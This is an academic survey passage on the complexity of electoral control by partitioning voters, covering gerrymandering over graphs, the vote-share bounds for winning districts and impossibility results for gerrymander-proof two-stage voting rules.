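A yes-instance of a control problem is an election, together with the candidate the chair cares about, in which the chair can succeed. Two control problems collapse under a voting rule if they have exactly the same yes-instances. Any result about the difficulty of one then holds for the other. Carleton and colleagues list several papers in which researchers did the same work twice because nobody had noticed a collapse.

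Only seven pairs of standard control types with the same kind of input collapse under every voting rule, and all seven involve partitioning candidates. Two voter-partition problems can therefore collapse only because of a property of the particular voting rule.

Under approval voting with ties-eliminate, a destructive chair who can deny candidate c sole victory can also make c lose outright. Suppose a split leaves c tied with d in the final. Then d has as many approvals as c in the whole electorate. The chair can instead put all the voters in one part, where c at best ties for first place and is eliminated.

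This argument fails for plurality, because d can tie c head to head and still have far fewer first places. Suppose three voters rank c first, and the other three rank d > c > e > f, e > d > c > f and f > d > c > e. Candidate c has more first places than any two rivals together, so c always reaches the final. The chair can also get d into the final by putting the voter who ranks d first in a separate part, and c and d then tie 3–3. Since c would beat e or f in the final, the chair can stop c from winning alone but not from sharing first place.

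The 2026 paper by Chavrimootoo and colleagues extends these comparisons to seven more voting rules. The effect is largest under ranked pairs, which sorts the head-to-head majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would create a cycle with those already accepted. The candidate at the top of the resulting order wins. This rule never has more than one winner if equal majorities are ordered by a fixed method, so neither the tie rule nor the treatment of shared first place matters.

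| Rule | Voter-partition problems that collapse | Different problems left, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | None | 8 |
| Bucklin | None | 8 |
| Fallback | None | 8 |
| Veto | Destructive, ties-eliminate: sole and shared victory | 7 |
| Approval | Destructive, ties-eliminate: sole and shared victory | 7 |
| Ranked pairs | All four constructive; all four destructive | 2 |

Chavrimootoo and colleagues also found no voter-partition collapses under Schulze, Copeland or Llull, three other rules based on head-to-head results, but left a few comparisons unresolved.

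Problems that don't collapse can still be related. Carleton and colleagues proved that under approval voting, if a destructive chair can deny c sole victory under ties-promote, the chair can also do so under ties-eliminate. The reverse is false, as an election with four voters shows. Suppose two voters approve only c, one approves only a and one approves only b. The chair can put one of c's supporters and one other voter in each subelection. Nobody then advances under ties-eliminate, but under ties-promote c advances and wins. Under plurality, neither tie rule is always better for the chair.

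### Whether hardness protects an election

The argument for treating resistance as protection is that a chair who has no fast way to find a winning split, and cannot check every split before the election, has to guess or give up. This argument is most plausible when there are many candidates. Hemaspaandra and colleagues have in mind automated uses of voting, such as combining rankings of web pages, which may have thousands or millions of candidates.

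But NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, and the proofs use elections that a real chair would rarely face. In the thirteen-voter example, eight of the nine candidates have the same number of approvals, so one misplaced voter can ruin the plan. As under plurality, the hardness disappears when there are only a few candidates, because a computer can then check every possible mix of ballots in V1.

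In experiments published in 2012, Jörg Rothe and Lena Schend tested how hard control is in practice by generating random elections under Bucklin, fallback and plurality voting and running search algorithms on control problems known to be NP-hard. In one of their models every ranking was equally likely, and in another the voters were grouped around two mainstream opinions. They concluded that NP-hard control problems can often be solved effectively in practice. Random ballots may differ a lot from real ones, so we can't infer from these experiments how often an actual chair would succeed. But the results are evidence against assuming that a chair would fail just because the problem is NP-hard.

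One reply is that there are limits on how good such methods can be. Harry Buhrman and John Hitchcock proved a theorem in 2008 which implies that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if a polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem made only subexponentially many errors among the inputs of each length. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger complexity classes built on top of NP, and most complexity theorists believe that it doesn't collapse.

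The theorem limits the number of errors, not their share of all inputs, so a method could still work often enough for a chair. There are 2^n inputs of n bits, and the theorem does not exclude a method that gets 2^√n of them wrong. For inputs of 10,000 bits, that would be 2^100 errors, or about 10^30, but only one input in 2^9,900. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the errors would fall on elections that anyone is likely to hold.

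### Approximate solutions

Bui and colleagues examine another possible way around hardness. Many NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that find a solution close to the best one, which may be enough for the chair. Under approval voting, for example, it is NP-hard to find the smallest group of extra voters who would make c win, but a fast algorithm can find a group that is larger by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the chair can add that many voters, the hardness gives little protection.

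Splitting the voters is different, because a split either makes c win or doesn't. One could still rank the winning splits, for instance by how equal the two parts are, as Brelsford proposed in a 2007 thesis. An approximation algorithm could then return a less equal split than the best one, but it would have to return a winning split whenever one exists, which would solve the NP-complete problem. Bui and colleagues conclude that no such algorithm exists for any NP-complete partition problem unless P = NP, however the splits are ranked. The result also holds when voters have different weights.

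The theorem applies to methods that must find a winning split in every election where one exists. It doesn't rule out a method that finds one in 99 of every 100 such elections, so it doesn't answer the objection about typical elections.

For partition problems in P, a fast algorithm that finds a winning split may not find the most equal one. Bui and colleagues suggest studying this open question, which matters to a chair who has to make the split look reasonable.

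### What the chair needs to know

All the fast algorithms above assume that the chair knows how people will vote. The Condorcet algorithm, however, only uses the order in which each voter ranks c and the two chosen rivals. It can also tolerate some mistakes in these rankings when the condition holds by a margin.

Suppose that among 1,000 voters, 400 rank c above both a and b, 200 rank c below both, 200 rank a > c > b and 200 rank b > c > a. Candidate c beats each rival by 600 votes to 400. The chair can put all the a > c > b voters in V1 and all the b > c > a voters in V2, and split each of the other two groups equally between them. Each part then has 500 voters, and c trails a by 100 votes in V1 and b by 100 votes in V2. Each a > c > b or b > c > a voter whom the chair puts in the wrong part reduces both leads by one. The chair can therefore misplace 100 of those 400 voters and still keep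 c out of the final, so a good canvass could give the chair enough information to succeed.

The chair has less room for error when the condition only just holds, or when constructive control depends on an exact cover. Lack of information can also make the computation harder, as when the chair must assign voters one at a time. But the coNP-hardness result for that setting applies to the problem of guaranteeing success whatever the later voters do. A chair willing to take a risk can instead choose the split that seems most likely to work.

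## From two groups to maps of districts

Erdélyi and colleagues criticize the standard model for letting the chair divide a state of 100 million people into one district with three voters and another with everybody else. They accept that lopsided divisions do occur, for instance in primaries when one party has only three members. But districts usually have roughly equal populations, a state usually has more than two of them, and people who live in the same building normally vote in the same district. They made each of these features into a variant of the model, and all three variants keep the final round.

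### Equal halves

The first variant, equipartition, requires V1 and V2 to be the same size, or to differ by one voter if the total is odd. Under plurality, constructive control is still easy with ties-eliminate and NP-complete with ties-promote. It also remains NP-complete under the Condorcet rule and approval voting.

The algorithm for plurality needs more care, though. When the parts can have any size, the chair may as well put all of the favourite's supporters in V1. With equal halves, putting them all there can make the favourite lose. Suppose five voters put p first, six put a first and three put b first, and b's supporters prefer a to p. If sizes don't matter, the chair can put p's five supporters in V1 with three of a's. In V2, a and b then tie at three votes each, so p is alone in the final. But V1 has eight voters and V2 has six, so with equal halves the chair has to move one of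 p's supporters to V2.

| Count | Votes for p | Votes for a | Votes for b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 (seven voters) | 4 | 3 | 0 | p goes forward |
| V2 (seven voters) | 1 | 3 | 3 | a and b tie, nobody goes forward |
| Final round, all fourteen voters | 14 | out | out | p wins |

If all five of p's supporters stayed in V1, it would have room for only two other voters. V2 would then contain at least four of a's supporters and at most three of b's. Candidate a would win V2 and beat p in the final by nine votes to five.

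The algorithm therefore tries every possible number of p's supporters in V1. It combines each number with every plan for V2 (a beatable winner, a tie between two rivals, or a first place for p) and every score the planned leaders of V2 could have. For each combination, it puts as many of the remaining voters as it can into V1 without letting anyone catch up with p. It then moves these voters to V2 until the halves are equal in size or another move would spoil the plan. The number of combinations is polynomial, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

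A size requirement can also change how hard a problem is. Erdélyi and colleagues constructed an artificial voting rule under which nobody can win the final unless the sizes of the two parts differ by 2, 6, 10 and so on. Under this rule with ties-promote, control by partition of voters is NP-complete, but if the parts must be equal, the answer is always no. A size requirement can also make a problem harder when the chair divides the candidates instead of the voters. Under a version of the Condorcet rule in which a candidate only has to tie or beat each rival, the problem is easy because the chair can give the favourite a group of its own. If the groups have to be equal and ties promote, the problem is NP-complete.

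### More parts, and groups that stay together

The second variant divides the voters into k parts instead of two, as when a dean asks three study sections to recommend one option each. Plurality remains vulnerable to constructive control under ties-eliminate for every fixed k. The algorithm tries every combination of winners, or tied pairs, and their vote counts across the k parts, and checks whether some partition of the voters produces those results.

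With ten candidates and a hundred voters, there are about 5,500 guesses for each part, so about 30 million combinations for two parts and more than 10^37 for ten. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of parts k, but the exponent grows with k. Erdélyi and colleagues left open how hard the problem is when k is part of the input, which is the more relevant question for a state with dozens of districts.

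In the third variant, every voter belongs to a group, such as the residents of a building, and each group must stay together. This requirement makes constructive control of plurality NP-complete even under ties-eliminate. A group can contain supporters of several candidates, so the chair can no longer place each rival's supporters separately.

The proof again uses Exact Cover by Three-Sets. The construction in the 2014 version seems to contain a small error, since the chair can make p win even without an exact cover, but a similar construction works. An example of it uses the numbers 1 to 6 and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5}. The candidates are the six numbers, p, c, d and e. Candidate p and each of the numbers have four supporters, and everyone except p's supporters ranks p last. The groups are as follows.

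- Each set has a group with one supporter of each of its three numbers and one supporter of e.
- One group has five supporters of c and three of e.
- One group has five supporters of d.
- The last group has p's four supporters and all the remaining supporters of the numbers.

Candidates c and d each have more supporters than p, so the chair has to put their groups in the part without p's supporters, where c and d tie at five votes. For p to win the other part with four votes, at least one supporter of every number must move to the part with c and d. The set groups that the chair moves there must therefore cover all six numbers. Each of these groups also adds a vote for e, who already has three there. Moving two groups raises e to five, which only adds e to the tie, but moving a third would let e win the part and then beat p in the final. So the chair can move only two groups, and their sets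 must form an exact cover.

A group of a hundred neighbours differs from a single voter with weight 100 because the neighbours can have any mix of preferences, while the weighted voter counts as a hundred identical ballots.

### Counting districts instead of holding a runoff

In the standard model, the whole electorate votes in the final round. This is a more basic difference from real district elections than the size or number of the parts. In a real district election, each district chooses a winner, and the candidate or party that wins the most districts wins overall. Maushagen and Rothe (2016), in *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections*, call the standard model only "remotely related" to gerrymandering.

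Suppose that six voters support A, nine support B, and the chair has to make three districts of five voters each.

| Division | District 1 (A–B) | District 2 (A–B) | District 3 (A–B) | Count of districts | Runoff of all voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 3–2 | 3–2 | 0–5 | A wins 2–1 | B wins 9–6 |
| Even | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | B wins 3–0 | B wins unopposed |

With the lopsided division, A wins two districts, and therefore the election, with 40% of the votes. Under the runoff model, the same division sends both A and B to the final, which B wins. A candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first always wins under the runoff model, however the voters are split, but can lose a district-based election if the voters are split in certain ways.

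The lopsided division works because many of B's votes don't help it win districts. B needs only one vote to win the third district but has five there, and it loses the other two districts despite having four votes in them. In the even division, A wins no districts, although it still has 40% of the votes. With many large districts, a group can win most of them with slightly more than a quarter of the votes.

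If the chair could draw any districts, control would be trivial. The chair could give two supporters of A a district each and put the other thirteen voters in the third, and A would win two of the three districts. Lewenberg, Lev and Rosenschein (2017), in *Divide and Conquer*, point out that rotten boroughs, the tiny constituencies that existed in Britain before 1832, made something like this possible. One of them, Old Sarum, had eleven voters and two members of parliament in 1831. The problem becomes interesting only with further restrictions, which most later models take from geography.

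### Voting at the nearest ballot box

In the model of Lewenberg and colleagues, voters live at points on a plane, and the chair chooses k places for ballot boxes from a given list. Everybody votes at the nearest box, and the voters at each box form a district. This rules out the long, winding districts usually associated with gerrymandering, but the chair still has a lot of power. In an example with eight voters and four possible places, the chair can make either the first or the second candidate win two of the three districts by choosing which three places to use.

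Lewenberg and colleagues proved that deciding whether a candidate can win a given number of districts is NP-complete, even with only four candidates. They also tested a greedy algorithm that starts with all the boxes and removes them one at a time. At each step, it chooses the removal that gives the favoured party the highest ratio of its own districts to its strongest rival's.

They ran the algorithm on the results of the 2015 elections in Israel and Britain, looking for maps on which a party would win more districts than any other. In Britain, it found such maps for the Scottish National Party and for the Democratic Unionist Party of Northern Ireland, whose voters live close together. It found none for the Liberal Democrats, the UK Independence Party or the Greens, which had more votes, but spread more thinly. In Israel, with no limit on how unequal the districts could be, it found maps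 for two parties with less than 7% of the vote each but none for Kulanu, which had 7.49%.

Some of these maps were very unequal. When Lewenberg and colleagues limited the inequality, they used the ratio from the US Senate, where the largest state has more than sixty times as many people as the smallest. But on one of the maps where Labour won in Britain, the largest district was only 2⅔ times the size of the smallest. The British data also treat each of the 650 constituencies as a single point, so the algorithm could combine constituencies but not divide them. A greedy algorithm can also miss a map that would let a party win. The successes are therefore better evidence than the failures, and they show that worst-case hardness doesn't protect real electorates.

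### Districts on a graph

Most later work represents the electorate as a graph, a collection of points with lines between some of them. *Gerrymandering Over Graphs* (Cohen-Zemach, Lewenberg and Rosenschein, 2018) introduced this approach. The points can be voters, with lines joining friends or colleagues. For a political map, the points are precincts or counties, each with a number of votes, and lines join those that share a border. The chair has to divide the graph into k connected districts so that p wins a given number of them.

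Cohen-Zemach and colleagues proved that this is NP-complete, again using Exact Cover by Three-Sets. For the six numbers and three sets above, their election has one supporter of p for each number, with a weight slightly above 1. Each set has three voters of weight 3 who support three different rivals. These three voters have lines to each other, and each has a line to the supporter of p for one of the set's numbers. No line joins two supporters of p, and no district can consist of a single voter.

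Every district that p wins therefore contains a rival's supporter with weight 3, and p needs at least three supporters there to outvote that one. Since p has six supporters, p can win at most two of the three districts, and winning two requires exactly three supporters in each. If a district contained two supporters of the same rival, their combined weight would be 6 and p would lose it. To avoid this, a district must connect its three supporters of p through the three voters of a single set. So p can win two districts only if two of the sets form an exact cover.

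The problem stays NP-complete on planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing lines. Any graph of bordering counties is planar. Cohen-Zemach and colleagues wanted to show that the voting alone makes the problem hard, so they did not require equal districts, because dividing a graph into equal parts is often hard in itself.

They also tested a greedy algorithm on random networks. Its success depended on homophily, the tendency of people with similar views to be connected. Dividing a network into a few districts was easier when homophily was low. When homophily was high, the algorithm did better with more districts.

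### Which maps are easy

In *Algorithms for Gerrymandering over Graphs*, Ito, Kamiyama and colleagues (2019) changed the goal slightly, so that p has to win more districts than any rival. They proved that deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete even with two candidates and two districts.

A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose p has two precincts with 11 votes each, and the opponent has four, with 3, 4, 6 and 7 votes. Each of p's precincts borders all four of the opponent's, and there are no other borders. If there are two districts, p must win both to win more than the opponent, so each district needs one of p's precincts and at most 10 of the opponent's votes. Since the opponent has 20 votes, the chair must split them evenly, by putting 3 with 7 and 4 with 6. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums is a well-known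 NP-complete problem.

But that problem is only hard when the numbers are extremely large. If precincts have a few thousand votes each, a computer can quickly list every vote total that a group of precincts can add up to. So this result doesn't imply that a real chair drawing two districts would have any trouble.

Other researchers looked for types of graph on which the chair's problem is easy. In *The Complexity of Gerrymandering Over Graphs*, Bentert, Koana and Niedermeier (2021) answered three questions that Ito and colleagues had left open about paths (single lines of points) and trees (connected graphs without loops). The table combines both papers' results for the goal of winning more districts than any rival.

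| Graph | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Star (one centre, with every other point joined only to it) | In general | – |
| Path | Any fixed number of candidates | Unlimited candidates, even with one vote per point |
| Tree | Two candidates | Three candidates, if vote totals can be extremely large |

On a path, the difficulty of the problem depends on the goal. If p only has to win a certain number of districts, the chair can work along the path and record, for each point and each number of districts so far, the most districts p can have won. This is fast for any number of candidates. If p has to win more districts than every rival, the chair must also track the rivals' districts, and the number of possible records grows rapidly with the number of candidates. In *Gerrymandering Planar Graphs* (2023), Dippel, Dupré la Tour and colleagues write that the hardness result for paths also applies when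 p only has to win a certain number of districts. That can't be right unless P = NP, and Bentert and colleagues explicitly exclude that goal from the result.

A few districts can also be easier to draw than many. To divide a tree with n points into k districts, the chair removes k − 1 lines, and trying every choice takes roughly n^k steps, according to *Parameterized Complexity of Gerrymandering* (2022). For paths, *Gerrymandering on graphs* (2021) gives an algorithm whose running time is exponential in k but polynomial in n. With 1,000 precincts and ten districts, n^k is 10^30, while 2^k is about a thousand. The path algorithm also works when a point has votes for several candidates, as real precincts do. Dippel and colleagues mention an earlier proof that makes a similar algorithm for trees very unlikely.

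Real maps are neither paths nor trees, so Dippel and colleagues studied planar graphs. They count a graph's layers by repeatedly removing its outermost points until none are left. If the numbers of layers and candidates are fixed and the vote totals are not too large, the chair's problem is in P, even with upper and lower limits on the size of each district. They say that practical maps have few layers.

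Even so, the algorithm is far from usable. For two candidates and three layers, the bound on its running time is n^23 × W^32, where n is the number of precincts and W is the total number of votes. With 100 precincts and 100,000 votes, the bound is about 10^206 steps. The result shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time on such maps, but a chair would do better with a greedy search.

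The problem is NP-complete on general planar graphs with two candidates. With an unlimited number of candidates, it is NP-hard to decide whether p can win even one district, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the maximum number of districts unless P = NP. But this limit only applies when the maximum is very small. If the number of candidates is fixed, every point has one vote, and p could win enough districts, a fast algorithm is guaranteed to win p a fraction of the maximum that depends only on the number of candidates. Computational difficulty is therefore much less of an obstacle than NP-completeness suggests for a party that wants many seats and can settle for fewer than the maximum.

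### Starting from an existing map

All these models let the chair draw a map from scratch. In practice, a map usually exists already, and the chair may not be able to change much of it. In *Gerrymandering*, Dey (2020) therefore asks whether the chair can make a candidate win by moving voters between existing districts within a budget. Dey calls this bribery, although the voters keep their preferences and only change district.

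The smallest number of moves that changes the winner measures how robust a map is. In the fifteen-voter election, B can win from the lopsided map in two moves if one of A's supporters in the first district swaps places with one of B's in the third. A single move would only produce a tie, with each side leading or sharing the lead in two districts. To make A win from the even map, the chair needs four moves, because A has to go from one vote behind to one vote ahead in two districts and each move changes the margin in a district by one. So the even map is more robust, at least against a chair who favours the other side.

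Dey studied four versions of the problem, which differ in whether districts have to be connected and whether all moves cost the same. All four are NP-complete, but some are much easier than others.

- If districts don't have to be connected and all moves cost the same, the problem is in P whenever the number of candidates, the number of districts or the budget is fixed.
- If districts don't have to be connected but costs differ, it is NP-complete even with two candidates.
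- If districts have to be connected and all moves cost the same, it is NP-complete even with two candidates and two districts.

The proof for unequal costs gives most moves an infinite cost, so each voter can go only to certain districts, much as geography would restrict them. For two parties on a real map, the difficulty therefore comes from the restrictions on where voters can go. If the map is a tree and the number of districts is fixed, the problem is in P even when districts must be connected and costs are unequal.

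### When the lines stay fixed

Voters can also change district on their own. *Reverse Gerrymandering* (Lev and Lewenberg, 2019) studies people who move between fixed groups to increase their influence, such as employees who can choose which division of a company to work in. In some cases they reach a stable arrangement where nobody wants to move again, but in general the moves can cycle, because each one changes which groups are worth joining. This isn't control in the usual sense, because there is no chair.

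A party that can't redraw district lines can move its candidates instead. *The Cost of Failure* (Chavrimootoo and Jeansonne, 2026) calls this recampaigning and gives several examples. Lauren Boebert changed districts within Colorado and won re-election to the House of Representatives in 2024. Starting in 1994, Nigel Farage stood in eight British constituencies before winning a seat in 2024. Kristina Keneally changed electoral divisions in Australia in 2022 and lost.

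In this model, the party knows how every voter ranks all the candidates and wants to place its own candidates in districts so that each of them wins. If a district can have only one winner, the party can list the districts where each candidate would win alone, then look for a way to give every candidate a different district from their own list. Suppose x can win in districts 1 and 2, y only in 1, and z in 2 and 3. Putting x in district 1 would leave nowhere for y, but putting y in 1, x in 2 and z in 3 works. This is a standard matching problem with a fast algorithm, even when placements have different costs and the party has a budget.

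If a district can have two winners, the problem is NP-complete under plurality. Two of the party's candidates in the same district take votes from each other, so the party has to find pairs that work in a particular district. Matching two candidates with a district is much harder than matching one. However, the problem is tractable when there are few districts and a fixed limit on winners per district, because the party can then place only a few candidates.

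The hardness result has limited relevance to real elections with several seats per district, because in the model two candidates win under plurality only if they tie for the most votes. In Mauritius, which Chavrimootoo and Jeansonne mention, most constituencies elect three members, and the three candidates with the most votes win without having to tie. In single-seat districts like those in Britain or the US House of Representatives, the computation is easy, and a party's main difficulty is predicting how people would vote for a candidate from elsewhere.

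## When a split cannot change the winner, and how far it can

In the fifteen-voter election, A won two of the three districts with 40% of the votes. No map could have given A all three, because a side that wins every district also has more votes in total than its opponent. So with two sides, the one that wins the most districts can have fewer votes overall only if its opponent wins at least one district.

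### Parts that agree

A voting rule satisfies reinforcement, also called consistency, if a candidate who wins every part always wins the whole. The formal version also covers ties. If one or more candidates are among the winners in both of two parts, those candidates and no others win the combined election.

Plurality and all other scoring rules satisfy reinforcement. A scoring rule gives candidates a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot. With three candidates, plurality gives 1, 0 and 0 points, veto gives 1, 1 and 0, and the Borda count gives 2, 1 and 0. A candidate's total is the sum of their points from each part, so a candidate who is level or ahead in every part is also level or ahead overall.

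A 1975 theorem by H. P. Young covers rules that take rankings, always elect somebody, and treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. Such a rule satisfies reinforcement exactly when it is a scoring rule, possibly with further scoring rules to break ties. The Condorcet rule falls outside the theorem because it sometimes elects nobody. A Condorcet winner of every part is also the Condorcet winner of the whole, since the majorities add up. But with three or more candidates, no rule can always elect somebody, elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and satisfy reinforcement.

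Instant-runoff voting, a widely used rule, violates it. If no candidate has a majority of first places, the one with the fewest drops out and those ballots go to their next choice. This repeats until someone has a majority. Suppose the first part has three voters with A > B > C, two with B > A > C and three with C > B > A. The second part has three with A > B > C and two with B > A > C.

| Count | First places (A–B–C) | Drops out | Final tally | Winner |
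|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 (eight voters) | 3–2–3 | B | A 5, C 3 | A |
| Part 2 (five voters) | 3–2–0 | Nobody | A 3, B 2 | A |
| All thirteen voters | 6–4–3 | C | B 7, A 6 | B |

A wins both parts but loses the full count, which voting theorists call the multiple-districts paradox. In part 1, B drops out before C's ballots can transfer to B. In the full count, B's two extra votes from part 2 keep B ahead of C, so C drops out and C's ballots go to B.

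In the runoff model, a chair who wants A to win can use this split, because A is the only candidate either part nominates for the final. Under a rule that satisfies reinforcement, the chair gains nothing from a split in which both parts elect A, since A would have won without it.

Reinforcement gives no protection when the parts elect different candidates. In the ten-voter plurality election, c had the most first places, but a won one room and b won the other. Veto also satisfies reinforcement, but under ties-eliminate a chair can prevent any candidate with at least two rivals from winning.

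### A quarter of the votes

With two sides and districts of equal size, the number of votes each side has limits what a chair can do, even one who can put any voter in any district. A side needs just over half of a district's votes to win it. If there are n districts, a side with a share p of all the votes has enough to make up half the votes in about 2pn districts. It can therefore win up to about 2pn districts if p is less than half, and all of them if p is more than half and the districts are large enough. To win a majority of the districts, a side needs just over half of the votes in just over half of the districts, or a little more than a quarter of all the votes.

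*Political Districting without Geography* (Benadè, Ho-Nguyen and Hooker, 2021) gives the exact maximum number of districts that a party with vote share p can win out of n large districts. The maximum is 2pn rounded down, or 2pn − 1 if 2pn is a whole number. For example, a party can win eight districts out of ten with 41% of the votes, but only seven with 40%.

An example with 25 voters in five districts of five illustrates the limits. Three votes win a district, so nine votes are enough to win three districts. The table shows the best and worst maps for A, with A's votes in each district.

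| Votes for A | Best map for A | Districts won | Worst map for A | Districts won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3, 3, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0 |
| 13 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 4 | 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 15 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5 | 5, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 17 | 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 5 | 5, 5, 3, 2, 2 | 3 |

A side with 17 votes wins a majority of the districts on every map, because its opponent has only 8. A side with 9 to 16 votes can win or lose, depending on the map. With many large districts, this range runs from about a quarter of the votes to about three quarters. In the runoff model, just over half of the votes guarantees victory.

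Nine votes are 36% of 25, well above a quarter, because a three-to-two majority in a district of five is 60%. With 101 districts of 10,001 voters each, the minimum is 51 × 5,001 = 255,051 votes, or 25.3%.

The best maps for a party, like the lopsided map of the fifteen-voter election, pack many of the opponent's supporters into a few districts and crack the rest, spreading them among districts where they narrowly lose. In an example from Benadè and colleagues, a party with 40% of the votes wins six of ten districts by packing the other four, where its opponent gets slightly more than 75% of the votes on average.

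A party can lose the districts it expects to win narrowly if the chair's forecast is slightly wrong. If the party wants an average margin of ε in the districts it wins, the maximum falls to 2pn/(1 + ε), rounded down. A party with 41% can win eight districts out of ten only if its margins average no more than 2.5 percentage points. With an average margin of ten points, it can win at most seven.

Geography often makes the maximum unattainable. According to Benadè and colleagues, about 30% of voters in Massachusetts are Republicans, but they are spread so evenly that Republicans would not win any district that the state's redistricting laws allow. Without geographic constraints, 30% of the votes could win nearly 60% of the districts. *Fair Division and Redistricting* (2014) suggests that Massachusetts is unusual, and that in most cases the party drawing the map can still win a much larger share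 of districts than of votes.

If the districts can differ in size, there is no such minimum. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which two voters, each alone in a county, can outvote the 998 voters in a third.

### More tiers

Adding another stage roughly halves the minimum share of votes needed to win again. Suppose 125 voters live in five regions, each with five districts of five voters, and a side needs a majority at every stage. Three votes win a district, so nine can win a region and 27, or 21.6%, can win the election. With large groups at every stage, the minimum is just over an eighth for three stages and just over a sixteenth for four.

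Small groups reduce the minimum less at each tier but leave room for more tiers. With groups of three, two of the three members must agree at every tier, so 4 voters out of 9 can win with two tiers, 8 out of 27 with three, and 2^k out of 3^k with k. For n voters, this minimum is about n^0.63, the figure Bartholdi and colleagues give. With thirteen tiers, 8,192 voters can outvote the rest of an electorate of about 1.6 million.

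Each voter in such a system has the same role, because swapping two voters in a group, or two whole groups of the same size, never changes a result. Bartholdi and colleagues call a voting rule equitable if, for any two voters, some rearrangement that never changes a result puts one in the other's place. They proved that under any equitable rule for n voters, a group that can decide the election by voting together must have at least √n members, or about 1,265 when there are 1.6 million voters. Under some equitable rules, a group at most about twice that size is enough, so giving every voter the same role does little to protect a majority.

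### Rules that ignore the partition

One could also look for a two-stage rule whose result never depends on how the voters are split into districts. Bervoets and Merlin (2010), in *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies*, show that majority voting at both stages does not meet this condition. In their example, five voters are split into three districts, and three voters support a while two support b. If a's supporters share a district and b's supporters have one each, b wins two districts to one. If two of a's supporters share a district with one of b's, and the other two voters have a district each, a wins two to one.

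Under majority voting, splitting voters into districts can change the winner because only each district's winner counts, so a three-to-two result has the same effect as five to nothing. Giving larger districts more weight doesn't prevent this. Suppose two of the three voters in one district choose b, and both voters in another choose a. With weights of three and two, b wins with only two of the five votes.

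Chambers (2007), in *Consistent representative democracy*, studied rules that use such weights. The same rule applies at both stages, and in the second stage every voter counts as having voted for the winner of their district. Chambers asked for three properties:

- Unanimity: if everybody votes for the same alternative, it wins.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who cast which vote.
- Representative consistency: the two-stage result equals the result of a direct vote, for every partition of every finite set of voters.

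Representative consistency and unanimity together imply reinforcement, because if all the districts elect c, then every voter counts as a supporter of c in the second stage. But representative consistency also applies when districts disagree, so it is far more restrictive than reinforcement.

With two alternatives, x and y, few rules satisfy representative consistency. Suppose that y wins when one person votes for x and another for y. In any larger electorate with votes for both, put one supporter of each in a district together and give everybody else a district of their own. The pair elects y, so in the second stage x has one supporter fewer and y has one more. Repeating this step eventually turns every vote into a vote for y, and by representative consistency no step changes the winner. So y must win whenever it has at least one vote, however many x has.

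Chambers's theorem shows that, for any finite number of alternatives, the only rules with all three properties are what Chambers calls partial priority rules. Such a rule puts the alternatives in a partial order, in which some pairs may be unranked. The winner depends only on which alternatives get at least one vote. Among the alternatives at or below all of these in the order, the winner is the one that ranks above all the others, and the order must ensure that such a winner always exists. For example, suppose a status quo ranks below x and y, which are not ranked against each other. Then x wins if everybody votes for it, and so does y, but if both get votes, the status quo wins even if nobody voted for it.

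Bervoets and Merlin made weaker assumptions about the form of the rule. In their model, each district can use its own method, the numbers of voters and districts are fixed, and the second stage uses only the names of the district winners. They required that a candidate with all the votes in a district wins it, and that no redrawing of the districts changes the overall result. They proved that either the same candidate wins whatever the votes, or every voter can overturn some unanimous vote of the others.

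With two candidates, the second possibility leaves only rules that require unanimity, including perverse versions in which a wins only if everybody votes for b. If the condition on unanimous districts applies only to districts with a single voter, parity rules are also possible. Under one of these, a wins a district by getting an odd number of votes, and wins the election by winning an odd number of districts. The result depends only on whether a's total vote is odd, so no map can change it. But in a five-voter election, a wins with one, three or five votes and loses with four. Bervoets and Merlin write that societies that want to avoid gerrymandering have "very few ugly options".

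Letting voters submit complete rankings doesn't help either. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) considers rules that combine rankings, possibly with ties, into a ranking for society. With at least four alternatives, no such rule satisfies all four conditions below, but Mori shows that for any three of them, some rule satisfies those three when the number of alternatives is finite.

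| Condition dropped | A rule that satisfies the other three |
|---|---|
| Representative consistency | The Borda count |
| If everybody prefers x to y, so does society | A tie between all alternatives, whatever the votes |
| All voters count alike | The ranking of whichever voter comes first on a fixed list |
| All alternatives count alike | Whichever submitted ranking comes first on a fixed list |

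The Borda count satisfies reinforcement, so this table also shows how much more representative consistency demands.

### What could give way

These theorems require a rule to withstand every partition, including some that no real chair could draw. Bervoets and Merlin acknowledge this limit of their model, since their proofs use districts with a single voter. If all districts had to be the same size, majority voting would still fail, as the 25-voter election shows, but other rules might succeed. Bervoets and Merlin say their two-candidate result still holds if every district has exactly two voters, but they leave open whether it holds for larger districts of equal size.

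Permanent boundaries would not make the result any closer to the overall vote. If the 25 voters happen to live in the pattern 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, the side with nine votes wins even if nobody planned it. Permanent boundaries would still satisfy someone who thinks the result of a federal election should depend on where people live, and who objects only to somebody choosing the boundaries for their effect on the result.

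Voters can also move between districts when the boundaries are fixed. Bervoets and Merlin prove that if redrawing the districts can ever change the result, in some situation one voter can change it by moving to another district. In their five-voter example, b wins when a's three supporters share a district. If one of them moves to a district with only one supporter of b, and a wins ties, a wins the election. Two voters in different districts can also agree to swap votes, which has the same effect as swapping homes.

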